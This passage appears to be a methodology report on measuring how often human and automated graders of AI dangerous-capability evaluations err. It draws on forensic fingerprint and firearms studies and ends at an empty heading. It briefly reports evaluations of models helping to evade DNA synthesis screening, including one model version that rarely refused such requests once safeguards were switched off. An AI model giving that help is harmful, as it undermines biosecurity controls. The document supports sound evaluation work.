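The last column is empty throughout. Anthropic publishes one measure of expert accuracy, but it concerns answering questions rather than grading. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, experts averaged 22.1 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent. Experts may grade more accurately than they answer, because recognising an error is often easier than solving a problem, and graders may have an answer key. But their score suggests that experts grading without a key could miss many of a strong model's mistakes. Red-teamers caught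 Mythos 5.1 making scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and giving doses that turned out to be guesses, but nobody knows how many similar errors they missed.

Automated graders have the same problem. Another of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic acknowledges that its automatic scoring may reject some valid designs (false negatives) and pass others that would not work (false positives). The company gives no rate for either error and plans to retire the test.

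### Pay, editing and time

Readers also need to know who paid the judges and who could change their conclusions. Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.1 include nothing about the experts' pay. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, disclosed more in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which concerned AI research rather than biology. It said that it worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

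This disclosure shows where influence was possible, but not whether Anthropic's edits mattered. Paid experts can still be right. A paid grader who marks unlabelled plans against a fixed rubric may have less room for bias than a volunteer who knows which model is being tested and decides what counts as impressive.

Experts' working conditions also include how much time they have. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, gives its timetable in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio finished its report on November 13, four days before the public release.

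SecureBio found early on that one version of the model, with some outside safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise quickly, but a short deadline may make graders less accurate when they judge whether a long laboratory protocol would work. An evaluator who measures graders' error rate without time pressure could therefore underestimate how often they err just before a release.

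### Studies that measured human judges

Evaluators often ask people to check a sample of an automated grader's work, which can also reveal the people's mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to validate an automated evaluator of AI models' responses to harmful requests. In a blind second pass, people relabelled 84 disputed responses and changed 18 of the labels, or 21 percent.

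Each changed label indicates at least one mistake, but 21 percent is not the error rate for human labelling in general. Disputed responses are probably harder than average, which would make the figure too high. However, reviewing only disputed cases misses the errors that nobody disputed.

The solution is to recheck some undisputed cases too. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, 84 are disputed, and a reliable second pass finds 18 errors among them. The evaluator then rechecks 100 of the other 916, chosen at random, and finds two errors. That suggests about 18 errors among all 916 (2 percent), which doubles the estimated total to about 36, or 3.6 percent of the full set.

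*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared automated graders with non-experts in the subject. The researchers tested five ways of instructing an AI model to grade open-ended work, using four sets of answers that experts had already scored. These covered persuasive essays, harmful requests and two kinds of biology task. For each grader, the researchers calculated the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its score and the experts' score, and adjusted it to make results on different scales comparable.

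The simplest method, which gives the model one rubric, worked best, reducing the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the study's baseline automated graders. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into many separate criteria, generally did worse. In several cases the single-rubric grader's scores were at least as close to the experts' scores as the non-experts' were, and the grading took less than a thousandth of the time and money.

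The human comparison was only a small pilot, covering the essays and one of the biology sets. It supports Dev and colleagues' advice to use automated graders in place of non-experts, or alongside them, in large evaluations, but it does not support replacing virologists. The study treated the experts' scores as correct, so it could not show how often the experts were wrong, and a more accurate automated grader would have been marked wrong each time it correctly disagreed with them. Dev and colleagues encourage developers to check automated graders against experts in the field before using them.

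A low mean absolute error can also hide a consistent bias. A grader who is always 10 points too generous has the same mean absolute error as one who is 10 points too generous half the time and 10 points too harsh the other half, but only the first shifts the average score. The RAND study reports its automated graders' bias separately, and evaluators should do the same for human graders.

The largest of these exercises, *GDPval* (2025), covered ordinary professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work, such as legal documents and engineering designs, without knowing whether a person or an AI model had produced them. The experts agreed with one another about 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them about 66 percent of the time, which makes the grader look almost as good as a person.

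A simplified calculation shows why agreement figures can mislead here. Assume that one of the two pieces of work is really better, that graders must choose one, that all experts are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent. If each expert is right with probability *q*, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71

This gives *q* ≈ 0.82 for experts who do better than chance, so each would be wrong about 18 percent of the time. Even a perfect grader would then agree with an expert only 82 percent of the time, because it would disagree whenever the expert was wrong. If the automated grader is right with probability *a*, its agreement with an expert is

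*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) = 0.66

and *a* comes to about 0.75. On these assumptions the automated grader makes 25 errors for every 18 that an expert makes, a bigger difference than 66 and 71 percent suggest.

The assumptions could understate the experts' true error rate, because professionals with similar training probably share some misconceptions. The real comparisons also allowed ties, and sometimes neither piece of work is objectively better. The 71 percent figure therefore cannot be converted into a trustworthy error rate. It does show that experienced people judging complex work in their own field disagree often enough that an evaluator should not rely on one grader per item.

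### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It is a standard for reporting evaluations, not for judging their quality. Under the standard, when people grade the answers, developers should describe the sample of graders and the grading process, and state how much the graders agreed. When a model grades the answers, developers should identify it, explain the process and state whether they compared it with human graders or other automated ones.

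Under the standard, developers should also explain how they created and checked the grading criteria, and describe any people whose performance they compare with the model's. They should report how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

The first version of STREAM applies to chemical and biological benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance for uplift studies. Anthropic's human-run exercises are therefore outside its main scope, but its questions are still useful for judging them. In the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the graders only as independent experts in the field. It disclosed that the same graders had rated every plan, but did not publish the scoring rubric or how closely the graders agreed. Its red-teaming results come closer to the standard because they include the rubric,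 the individual ratings and the chemists' disagreement, although Anthropic does not explain why the dissenter gave a 0.

Developers can legitimately withhold some details, because a rubric that lists the mistakes that would make a weapons protocol fail could help someone avoid them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Developers would rarely need to do this for the number of graders or their rate of agreement, since neither would help anyone build a weapon.

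STREAM requires developers to report a figure for agreement between human graders, but not the graders' false positive or false negative rates, so even full compliance would leave the graders' accuracy unknown. To report those rates, a developer would need test cases with known answers.

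## Building test cases with known answers

To measure graders' error rates, an evaluator needs cases whose answers do not depend on the graders being tested. The evaluator can plant an error in a correct answer, carry out the task to see whether the answer works, use outputs from AI models of known strength, or ask an independent panel. All four methods can produce wrong answer keys or unrealistic cases, so combining them is safer.

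### Planting errors

In a common classroom experiment, students make bacteria glow by giving them a jellyfish gene. They briefly warm the bacteria to 42°C so the DNA gets in, then grow them on a gel containing a sugar that switches the gene on. An evaluator could take a written protocol for this experiment and either delete the sugar or change 42°C to 82°C, which would kill the bacteria. Graders then judge whether the protocol would work.

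Someone outside the group under test should make each change to a protocol, and a second specialist should confirm that it ruins the result. A change to 43°C, for example, would probably leave the experiment working, so a grader who passed that version would be right. Graders also need to see sound protocols, or someone who failed everything would get a perfect score. They should have to name the fault too, because a grader can fail a bad protocol for a fault it doesn't have. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a study of automated checks on research claims, scores verdicts and detected faults separately for this reason.

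*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test human experts, though in education. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI model's ratings and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed. The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 AI ratings by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its ratings had been changed.

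The researchers later discarded eight of the 34 planted errors as invalid. The experts caught the other 26 only 44 percent of the time, counting an error as caught if they rated their agreement with the AI at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct AI ratings. They seldom acted on the errors they noticed, revising 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI's rating was false and 17 percent where it was right. An evaluator who copies this design should decide in advance whether to score graders on the errors they flag or on their final grades.

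Evaluators should also avoid the study's use of an answer key that was not independent of the people under test. A single researcher set the reference ratings after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. The researchers also excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video to detect, so the 44 percent figure leaves out the sort of mistake that a dangerous-capability grader most needs to catch. One biology video contained a real error of this kind, which placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI noticed it, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

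Planting errors takes little effort, since a specialist can make many faulty versions of one good protocol. The main drawback is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes a set of automated checks on AI-written database queries. The checks that followed fixed rules blocked every planted error of the kind they covered, and those that used an AI judge blocked 70 to 90 percent of theirs. But the system blocked only 43.7 percent of the model's own wrong answers. It also blocked about a third or more of the correct original queries, so it would have blocked some of the altered ones even without the planted errors.

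People who plant errors may also choose unrepresentative kinds. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in scientific papers, spread evenly across categories, and acknowledged that some kinds may be more common than others in real papers. All the AI reviewers tested struggled with omissions. An evaluator can make planted errors more realistic by collecting mistakes that models have made in past evaluations, such as the tenfold scaling errors red-teamers found in Mythos 5.1, and inserting similar ones into sound answers.

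### Carrying out the task

An evaluator can often run software and compare its output with the correct result, which gives a better answer key than opinion does. In *From Prose to Properties*, a checker that applied fixed calculations found all 553 planted faults, while two AI judges with the same evidence found 62 and 58 percent of them. An answer key based on tests can still be wrong, because a program can pass every test and fail on an input nobody tested.

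Confirming whether a laboratory protocol works takes more effort. Technicians should follow the text literally, since a skilled person may correct a mistake without noticing it. They should also run a protocol they know works alongside it, to help tell whether a bad reagent or faulty machine caused a failure. Repeating the test makes them less likely to label a sound protocol as faulty. If a sound protocol fails by chance 20 percent of the time, three independent runs would all fail only 0.8 percent of the time.

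This method can take weeks of laboratory time per batch, which tempts evaluators to choose short, simple procedures. Graders may find these easier to assess than the long protocols in a real evaluation.

### Using models of known strength

An evaluator can also give graders answers from a strong model and a weak one. Suppose the strong model is right 90 percent of the time on questions with checked answers, and the weak one 30 percent. The evaluator collects 100 answers from each to similar questions, removes anything that identifies the model, and shuffles them. This costs almost nothing, and the mistakes are ones the models actually made.

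However, the evaluator knows only how often each model is right, not which answers are right. If the evaluator labelled all hundred of the strong model's answers correct and all hundred of the weak model's incorrect, about 10 labels in the first set and 30 in the second would be wrong, and a perfect grader would appear to err 20 percent of the time. The method works better as a rougher check. A good grader should pass about 90 of the strong model's answers and 30 of the weak model's, and one who passes 60 of each evidently cannot tell the two sets apart.

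Even a grader who passes 90 and 30 answers may have passed the wrong ones. Stronger models also tend to write more polished prose, which graders may reward. Rewriting all the answers in one style reduces this problem if the rewriting doesn't correct or introduce mistakes.

### Asking an independent panel

When nobody can safely or affordably carry out a task, specialists who are not being tested can supply the answers. Each should first work alone, without seeing answers from the others or from an AI, and with more time and better references than the graders will have. They then discuss their disagreements and set aside any case they cannot resolve. If three specialists spend two hours on each case at $100 an hour, roughly what GPQA paid, 100 cases cost $60,000.

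The panel may share the graders' misconceptions, in which case the answer key will count those errors as correct. Setting aside unresolved cases also makes the test easier, because the hardest cases are the most likely to divide a panel. The evaluator should report how many cases it set aside.

Some disagreements come from flaws in the question. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the UK AI Security Institute revises each question and its marking guidance together over two or three rounds, each time after people or AI systems have answered the question. They treat difficulty in grading the answers as a sign that the guidance needs work.

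### When the answer key is wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that developers use to compare AI models. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes and recruited nearly 1,000 contributors. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI analysis, and estimated that about 29 percent had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

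The makers' selection method probably contributed. They accepted only questions that leading models failed, and did not expect their reviewers to verify every solution in full. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys, and that models correctly answer 80 percent of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. But it removes almost none of the faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The faulty share rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent. An evaluator who builds a test from cases that earlier graders got "wrong" would raise the share of faulty keys in the same way.

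*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the makers' reply, puts expert disagreement at about 18 percent for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and 15.4 percent for the whole public set. The subset's figure would have been 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. The makers argued that a single reviewer can miss crucial evidence, such as a decades-old paper, and that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily check. They also invited the public to report errors and announced a regularly updated version.

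The makers are right that one reviewer's objection does not prove an answer wrong. But in their own audits of the whole set, auditors, organisers and the original writers discussed disputed questions back and forth until they agreed, so writers had a say in whether their own answers were wrong. In any case, an answer key with 15 percent of its answers in dispute would be useless for measuring a grader who errs 5 percent of the time.

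*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions fixed only a faulty explanation or bad formatting. Two expert teams independently proposed each repair, and other experts chose the final version. Models' scores typically rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 on questions whose problem or answer had changed. On those questions, GPT-5.2 went from 14 to 52 percent. Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find and repair errors, which may have tilted the new answer key towards answers that models give. The increase in scores is therefore not independent proof that the corrections are right.

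A faulty key does the same to human graders. Suppose an evaluator has 200 protocols, of which 20 are dangerous, and the key mislabels 10 percent of each kind:

| | Key: dangerous | Key: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Truly harmless | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

A perfect grader disagrees with the key on 20 of the 200 protocols and so appears to err 10 percent of the time. The key lists 36 protocols as dangerous, and the grader correctly calls 18 of them harmless, so the apparent false negative rate is 50 percent. The apparent false positive rate is only 1.2 percent, or 2 of the 164 protocols the key lists as harmless.

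For imperfect graders, let *e* be the grader's true error rate and *k* the share of wrong labels in the key. If there are two possible answers and the grader's errors are unrelated to the key's, then

apparent error rate = *e*(1 − *k*) + *k*(1 − *e*)

If the grader and the answer key are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, the grader appears to err 18 percent of the time. If they make the same mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same textbook, the grader's apparent error rate is zero.

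Evaluators should recheck the answer key whenever good graders dispute it. They should also recheck a random sample of undisputed answers to find cases where the graders and the key are both wrong.

### Choosing the difficulty

Easy test cases make graders look more accurate than they are. Dong and colleagues' experts caught 55 percent of planted errors when the false rating was four points off, 41 percent when it was three and 29 percent when it was two. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every automated reviewer likewise caught more blatant errors than subtle ones on average. An evaluator could therefore report a detection rate of either 29 or 55 percent for the same experts, depending on which errors were planted.

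Giving a test to non-experts as well as experts helps to show whether it requires the expertise it is meant to measure. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, gave 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices pairs of prints that were very difficult to tell apart. The experts wrongly declared a match in 12 percent of non-matching pairs, compared with 52 percent for the novices. The gap was much smaller for matching pairs, where experts missed 23 percent and novices 30 percent. If biology students did as well as virologists on a test for graders, the cases would probably not be testing knowledge of virology.

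Borderline cases need deliberate sampling because they are often rare but can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If 5 percent of ordinary outputs are borderline, a random sample of 100 will contain about five. The FBI's black-box study dealt with a similar problem by searching a fingerprint database for look-alikes. An AI evaluator could make half the test cases borderline and correct for this afterwards. Suppose graders err on 2 percent of clear cases and 30 percent of borderline ones. They would err on 16 percent of the test, but their estimated error rate on ordinary work would be

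0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

Readers need the 30 percent figure as well as the 3.4 percent, especially if the model is close to a threshold.

### Choosing the mix and keeping it secret

Robson and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of each kind of case. In their example, a disease affects 1 percent of people, so a doctor who tells everyone they are healthy is 99 percent accurate but cannot diagnose the disease. With equal numbers, the same doctor would score 50 percent, and the evaluator would have enough cases of each kind to estimate both error rates.

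The mix can also change how people judge. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, asked more than 200 trainees and novices to compare 100 pairs of fingerprints. For some participants half the pairs matched, and for others 90 percent did. With more matches, the false positive rate rose from 45 to 70 percent, while the false negative rate fell from 29 to 13 percent. Participants had become readier to say "match" but were no worse at telling prints apart, and trainees were as susceptible as novices. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, also found more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer.

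A grader who expects nearly every output to be harmless may miss more of the dangerous ones. Evaluators should not tell graders the share of dangerous cases or give them feedback during the test. Participants in the study by Growns and colleagues learned after every comparison whether they had been right, so they could work out the mix. Evaluators should also choose each case's type at random, so that graders can't use a fixed total to guess the remaining cases. Since dangerous outputs may be rare in real work, evaluators could add a separate batch with few dangerous cases and see whether the false negative rate rises.

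### Using harmless substitutes

An answer key for weapons protocols could help an attacker, as a detailed rubric could. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using a harmless substitute, such as a protocol for making bacteria glow. Its answer key would be of little use to an attacker, so evaluators can share the test cases with more graders and outside reviewers, and a leak would do less damage. The substitute should require similar skills to the dangerous task, but not be so similar that solving it teaches someone how to do that task.

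The substitute may give misleading results even when the techniques look alike. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* that there is less public information about laboratory work with the plague bacterium than with *E. coli*, but plenty about its history as a weapon. A model trained on this material might be better or worse with the real agent than with the substitute. The same might be true of graders, who may know the usual mistakes with *E. coli* from experience but have to work out those with the plague bacterium from first principles.

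Ackerman and colleagues kept dangerous bacteria in their benchmark and reduced the hazard by not supplying an answer key. Instead, fifteen experts rated 942 responses for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. This approach preserves realism, but without a key nobody can tell how often the experts were wrong.

An evaluator could use harmless cases for most of the test and give a few vetted graders a small set of real protocols in a secure setting. Both sets should contain the same kinds of error, such as a wrong concentration or a missing step. If graders catch far fewer errors in the real protocols, the error rate measured on the harmless cases is too low.

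## Running a black-box study

Once an evaluator has cases with known answers, they can test the experts on them. The FBI's studies of fingerprint and firearms examiners offer a detailed procedure, most of which would suit people who grade AI outputs. Its weakest part is recruitment, because most of the participants were volunteers. Statisticians have also criticised the firearms studies so severely that the published error rates are in dispute.

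### The procedure

The first step is to write a plan that covers the cases, the permitted answers and the scoring. *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) describes how the FBI and the Ames Laboratory prepared a test of firearms examiners. It advises against changing the plan after seeing early results, because doing so could compromise the study. The researchers also piloted the test on FBI examiners and left those results out of the main study. The Ames Laboratory labelled and posted the specimens, and the staff who corresponded with participants did not have the answers, so they could not reveal them. An AI developer could hire an outside organisation to do the same.

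The evaluator then chooses the experts. To learn how often a developer's own graders err, the evaluator can test all of them or a random sample. Forensic researchers have usually issued an open call instead. One such call, the FBI's *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), told examiners that the study would benefit society by helping to "ensure the continued admissibility of fingerprint evidence in court". This wording may attract people who want to defend their field, and it reveals which result the organisers hope for. A developer should not tell graders what it hopes to find.

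Each expert should get a different but overlapping set of cases. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints, drawn at random from 744, so an average of 23 examiners judged each pair. Varying the pairs made the results less dependent on any particular set of 100, and the overlap helped the researchers tell a careless examiner from one who happened to get hard cases.

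Experts should not know the answers or the mix of cases. When the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation, repeated the fingerprint study in 2022, they gave each examiner 80 non-matching pairs and 20 matching ones without disclosing the proportion (To and Cuellar 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). Because every examiner had the same proportion, one who guessed it could have told the others. The firearms researchers varied the share of matches between 20 and 46 percent, which makes such a tip much less useful.

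The software should also stop experts from skipping cases, because they may skip the hardest ones and so appear more accurate than they are. The draft instructions for the *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study* told examiners that they would see one pair at a time and could not change an answer after submitting it. Examiners could practise on three pairs first. They had to retype each pair's number, which helps to separate clerical slips from errors of judgment. After a definite conclusion, they had to say how surprised they would be if another qualified examiner disagreed. Graders could answer the same question, so that the evaluator can check whether they know which of their verdicts are doubtful.

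To and Cuellar report that one participant registered twice and that a file-naming error left the 2022 study with 151 non-matching pairs and 149 matching ones, instead of the planned 150 of each. Some examiners also stopped early, so the researchers received about 91 percent of the responses they had planned.

Some months later, the evaluator gives each expert a few of the same cases again without saying so. This measures repeatability, provided the experts don't recognise the cases. Before sending the bullets out again, the firearms researchers removed any marks that examiners had made on them and changed the labels.

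The last step is to publish the raw data. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, found that few researchers had done so. When they asked for the firearms data, an Ames researcher replied that the FBI had not given permission to share it, though the FBI team later released part of it. Khan and Carriquiry want researchers to list every case assigned to each expert, including those the expert left unanswered, and to label each answer with codes for the expert and the case. Outsiders can then recalculate the error rates under other rules for missing or inconclusive answers.

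### What the studies found

The main results were as follows:

| Study | Examiners | Responses | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, published 2011 | 169 | 17,121 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Fingerprints, published 2025 | 156 | 14,224 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Firearms, bullets | 173 | 4,320 | 0.66% | 2.87% |
| Firearms, cartridge cases | 173 | 4,320 | 0.93% | 1.87% |

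The false negative rates in the two fingerprint studies are closer than they appear in the table. The later study's rate is a share of all responses to matching pairs, including those where the examiner thought a print was unusable. The earlier study's rate is 5.3 percent when calculated the same way.

Ulery and colleagues found that 85 percent of examiners wrongly excluded at least one matching pair, although 65 percent had said they knew of no such mistake since training. Examiners seldom learn that they have missed a match, so experience may not correct these errors. Graders have a similar problem if nobody tries the protocols they reject. In the study, length of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Certified examiners reached more definite conclusions than uncertified ones but were about equally accurate. Both results support PCAST's refusal to accept experience or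 certification in place of testing.

False positives were much rarer. Five examiners made all six of these errors, and no two made the same one. In four of the six cases, the examiner had not rated the comparison as difficult. Lawyers introduced the study in court almost immediately, according to the National Institute of Justice, although Ulery and colleagues had warned that its error rates would not represent all situations.

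Seven months after the first test, 72 of the examiners judged 25 of their earlier pairs again without knowing that the pairs were repeats. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that they repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications and 90.1 percent of their exclusions. They repeated none of the four retested false positives, but 30 percent of the false negatives. The researchers estimated that an independent second examiner would contradict 81 percent of false negatives, while the same examiner looking again would contradict 70 percent. A second examiner catches more of them partly because the most error-prone examiners make a disproportionate share of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate.

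Examiners often withdraw an error without correcting it. Of the 226 false negatives that examiners reconsidered, they changed only 47 to a correct identification. In another 111 cases, they called the comparison inconclusive or the print unusable. If one grader only doubts another's verdict, someone still has to work out the right answer.

The FBI and Noblis ran the 2022 study because the bureau's fingerprint database had grown from about 58 million people to 128 million. A larger database contains more look-alikes, which could cause more false matches, but the researchers found no evidence of an increase. One participant made most of the false positives. Without that person, the published rate would have been about half as high or lower. No other examiner reproduced any of the false positives, but examiners did reproduce about 15 percent of the false negatives.

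The firearms researchers deliberately made their test hard by using guns with parts made one after another, which leave similar marks, and steel ammunition, which takes fewer marks than brass. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports that 139 of the 173 examiners made no errors on bullets, counting inconclusive answers as acceptable. Ten examiners made all 20 false positives on bullets, and one of them declared a match in 4 of 18 non-matching sets. The average false-positive rate of 0.66 percent therefore describes neither those ten nor the other examiners well. An evaluator should report how errors are spread among graders as well as the average.

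### The dispute over volunteers and design

Khan and Carriquiry know of no forensic black-box study that chose its examiners at random. People who volunteer for a long, difficult test may differ from those who don't, and the mix of participants can greatly affect the result. In a study of palm prints, examiners employed outside the United States were 18 percent of the participants but made half the false positives.

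Khan and Carriquiry also argue that the firearms study's entry rules favoured better examiners. Its planners wanted members of the main professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts who had dealt with US courts and found that only 38 percent were both members and publicly employed. However, the FBI team did not apply the rules strictly. According to their results paper, participants did not have to be members, and 18 of the 157 who answered a question about accreditation worked in unaccredited laboratories. The 38 percent figure therefore understates how many of these experts could have taken part. The more basic complaint, that all the participants chose to take part, still applies.

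Volunteering can bias an error rate in either direction. The 72 fingerprint examiners who were willing to return for the retest had been less accurate than the others in the first test, with a false negative rate of 8.8 percent compared with 6.4 percent.

The researchers had defended their approach in advance. Ulery and colleagues wrote that a representative sample was not feasible because nobody has a list of all US fingerprint examiners. Monson and colleagues argued that US law requires informed consent, so participants in this kind of research always select themselves to some extent. Both points are correct, but neither makes an open call necessary. Khan and Carriquiry suggest inviting people chosen at random from professional associations' membership lists. Some would refuse, but researchers would at least know how many. AI developers have less excuse than forensic researchers because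 they can list all the graders they employ.

In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 studies and concluded that none could establish the validity of firearms examination. No study's researchers had calculated in advance how many guns and examiners they needed, or shown that their examiners, guns and conditions were representative of real cases. Cuellar and colleagues also objected to how the studies handled inconclusive answers, missing answers and statistical uncertainty.

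Cuellar and colleagues' criticism of the uncertainty calculations matters for test design because some guns leave marks that are much harder to tell apart than others. In the FBI and Ames study, the share of non-matching cartridge cases that examiners correctly excluded ranged from 26 to 86 percent, depending on which of 27 Beretta pistols of the same model had fired them. Yet the researchers calculated their margin of error as if only the examiners varied, and put the upper limit on the false positive rate for cartridge cases at 1.57 percent. Cuellar and colleagues calculated that, with only 37 guns, the data could not rule out a rate of 18 percent.

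The 18 percent figure shows how little a study with 37 guns can rule out. It is not evidence that examiners make false matches 18 percent of the time. The calculation used the number of guns, the overall error rate and the study's design, but not the data on which guns the errors involved. A study of graders in AI evaluations would have the same weakness if it tested them on hundreds of answers that all came from one model or concerned one procedure.

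Defenders of forensic science reject all-or-nothing standards for these studies. The Department of Justice had already done so when it rejected PCAST's framework. In *Towards cumulative forensic science*, a direct reply to the 2024 review, Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026) argued that a study with a single flaw can still add to a body of evidence, although they agreed that the firearms research as a whole had not avoided the flaws.

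Chin and colleagues' position is more useful for AI evaluators. Even a study of volunteers can show that experts make a certain kind of error, that a few people make most of the errors, or that a second opinion catches many of them. Estimating a reliable error rate for a whole profession requires much more, including a representative sample of experts and cases.

### A specimen study of biology graders

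Suppose a developer employs 20 biologists to judge whether AI-written laboratory protocols would work. An outside organisation collects 60 harmless protocols from several AI models, covering several kinds of laboratory work, and confirms that they are sound. It then makes a faulty version of each, which gives 120 protocols.

The organisation can use coin tosses to assign answers to graders. It puts the graders into ten pairs and, for each protocol, makes a separate toss for each pair to decide which member gets the sound version and which gets the faulty one. Every grader judges 60 answers and never sees both versions of a protocol, because comparing them would reveal the fault. Exactly ten graders judge each answer. The number of faulty protocols varies from grader to grader, usually between about 22 and 38.

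Graders work alone and see one answer at a time, in random order. They say whether the protocol would work, would fail or is impossible to judge, and they name any fault they find. About three months later, each grader judges ten of the same answers again, with different formatting and no warning.

The organisation should choose five of these repeats at random and five from the answers that the grader got wrong, adding more random ones if there were fewer than five errors. Ten random repeats might include only one error, which would show little about whether graders repeat their mistakes. The organisation should calculate general repeatability from the five random repeats alone, because errors would otherwise be over-represented.

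A developer short on time could shorten the gap between the first and second grading of the same protocol. Fingerprint examiners gave the same answer about whether a print was good enough to support an identification 92 percent of the time after about a week and 90 percent after seven months. But graders may remember a written protocol better than examiners remember a print.

The design produces the following data:

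| Feature | Data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and faulty versions | 600 judgments of each | False positive and false negative rates |
| Ten graders per answer | 5,400 pairs of judgments | Reproducibility, and whether graders make the same mistakes |
| 60 answers per grader | About 30 sound and 30 faulty | Large differences between graders |
| Ten repeats per grader | 200 pairs of judgments | Repeatability, and whether graders repeat their mistakes |

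If each judgment takes half an hour, the graders will spend 700 hours on the study. At $100 an hour, that comes to $70,000, plus the cost of preparing the cases.

The overlap between graders shows whether a second opinion would help. Suppose they miss 90 of the 600 faults they see, or 15 percent. If every fault were equally easy to miss and the graders' errors were independent, a second grader would catch 85 percent of the first grader's misses. But suppose that 80 of the 90 misses involve the same ten faults, each missed by eight of its ten graders, and that the other ten misses involve ten different faults. When one grader misses one of the hard faults, seven of the other nine have missed it too. The chance that a second grader repeats a randomly chosen miss is then

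(80 × 7/9 + 10 × 0) / 90 ≈ 69%

Adding a second grader would therefore catch only 31 percent of the misses. The developer would do better to train its graders on those ten faults or find someone who already recognises them. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the first fingerprint study. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude a matching pair 0.85 percent of the time, compared with about 0.3 percent if all matching pairs had been equally hard.

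The study is much less informative about individual graders. Suppose all 20 have a true miss rate of 10 percent and each sees 30 faults. By luck alone, about one would probably catch every fault, and one or two would miss at least six. A developer that promoted the first and dismissed the others would be acting on chance. It could instead give the graders with the worst scores another set of cases before deciding anything. Ulery and colleagues also could not measure individual false positive rates precisely, because each examiner saw an average of only 33 non-matching pairs.

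A pool of 20 graders also limits what the developer can conclude about groups. If 19 graders wrongly reject 5 percent of sound protocols and one rejects half of them, the overall rate is about 7 percent. That rate describes this team's work fairly, but another team without such a person would have a rate of 5 percent. Comparisons between specialities are even weaker. If only four graders are virologists, one careless virologist could make the whole speciality look unreliable.

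The study also cannot measure the rate of very rare errors. If graders wrongly reject one sound protocol in 1,000, the 600 judgments of sound protocols will probably include no such error. The developer could not distinguish that rate from zero, or from a rate several times as high.

Small pools also make it harder to publish the data without revealing who the graders are. The FBI could keep each examiner anonymous among more than 150 others, but colleagues might easily identify the only plant pathologist in a group of 20. The organisation could publish every judgment with a code in place of the grader's name, leave out the graders' specialities and show the full file to an independent reviewer. It should also tell graders before they agree to take part whether their employer will see their individual scores.

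## Calculating the error rate and its uncertainty

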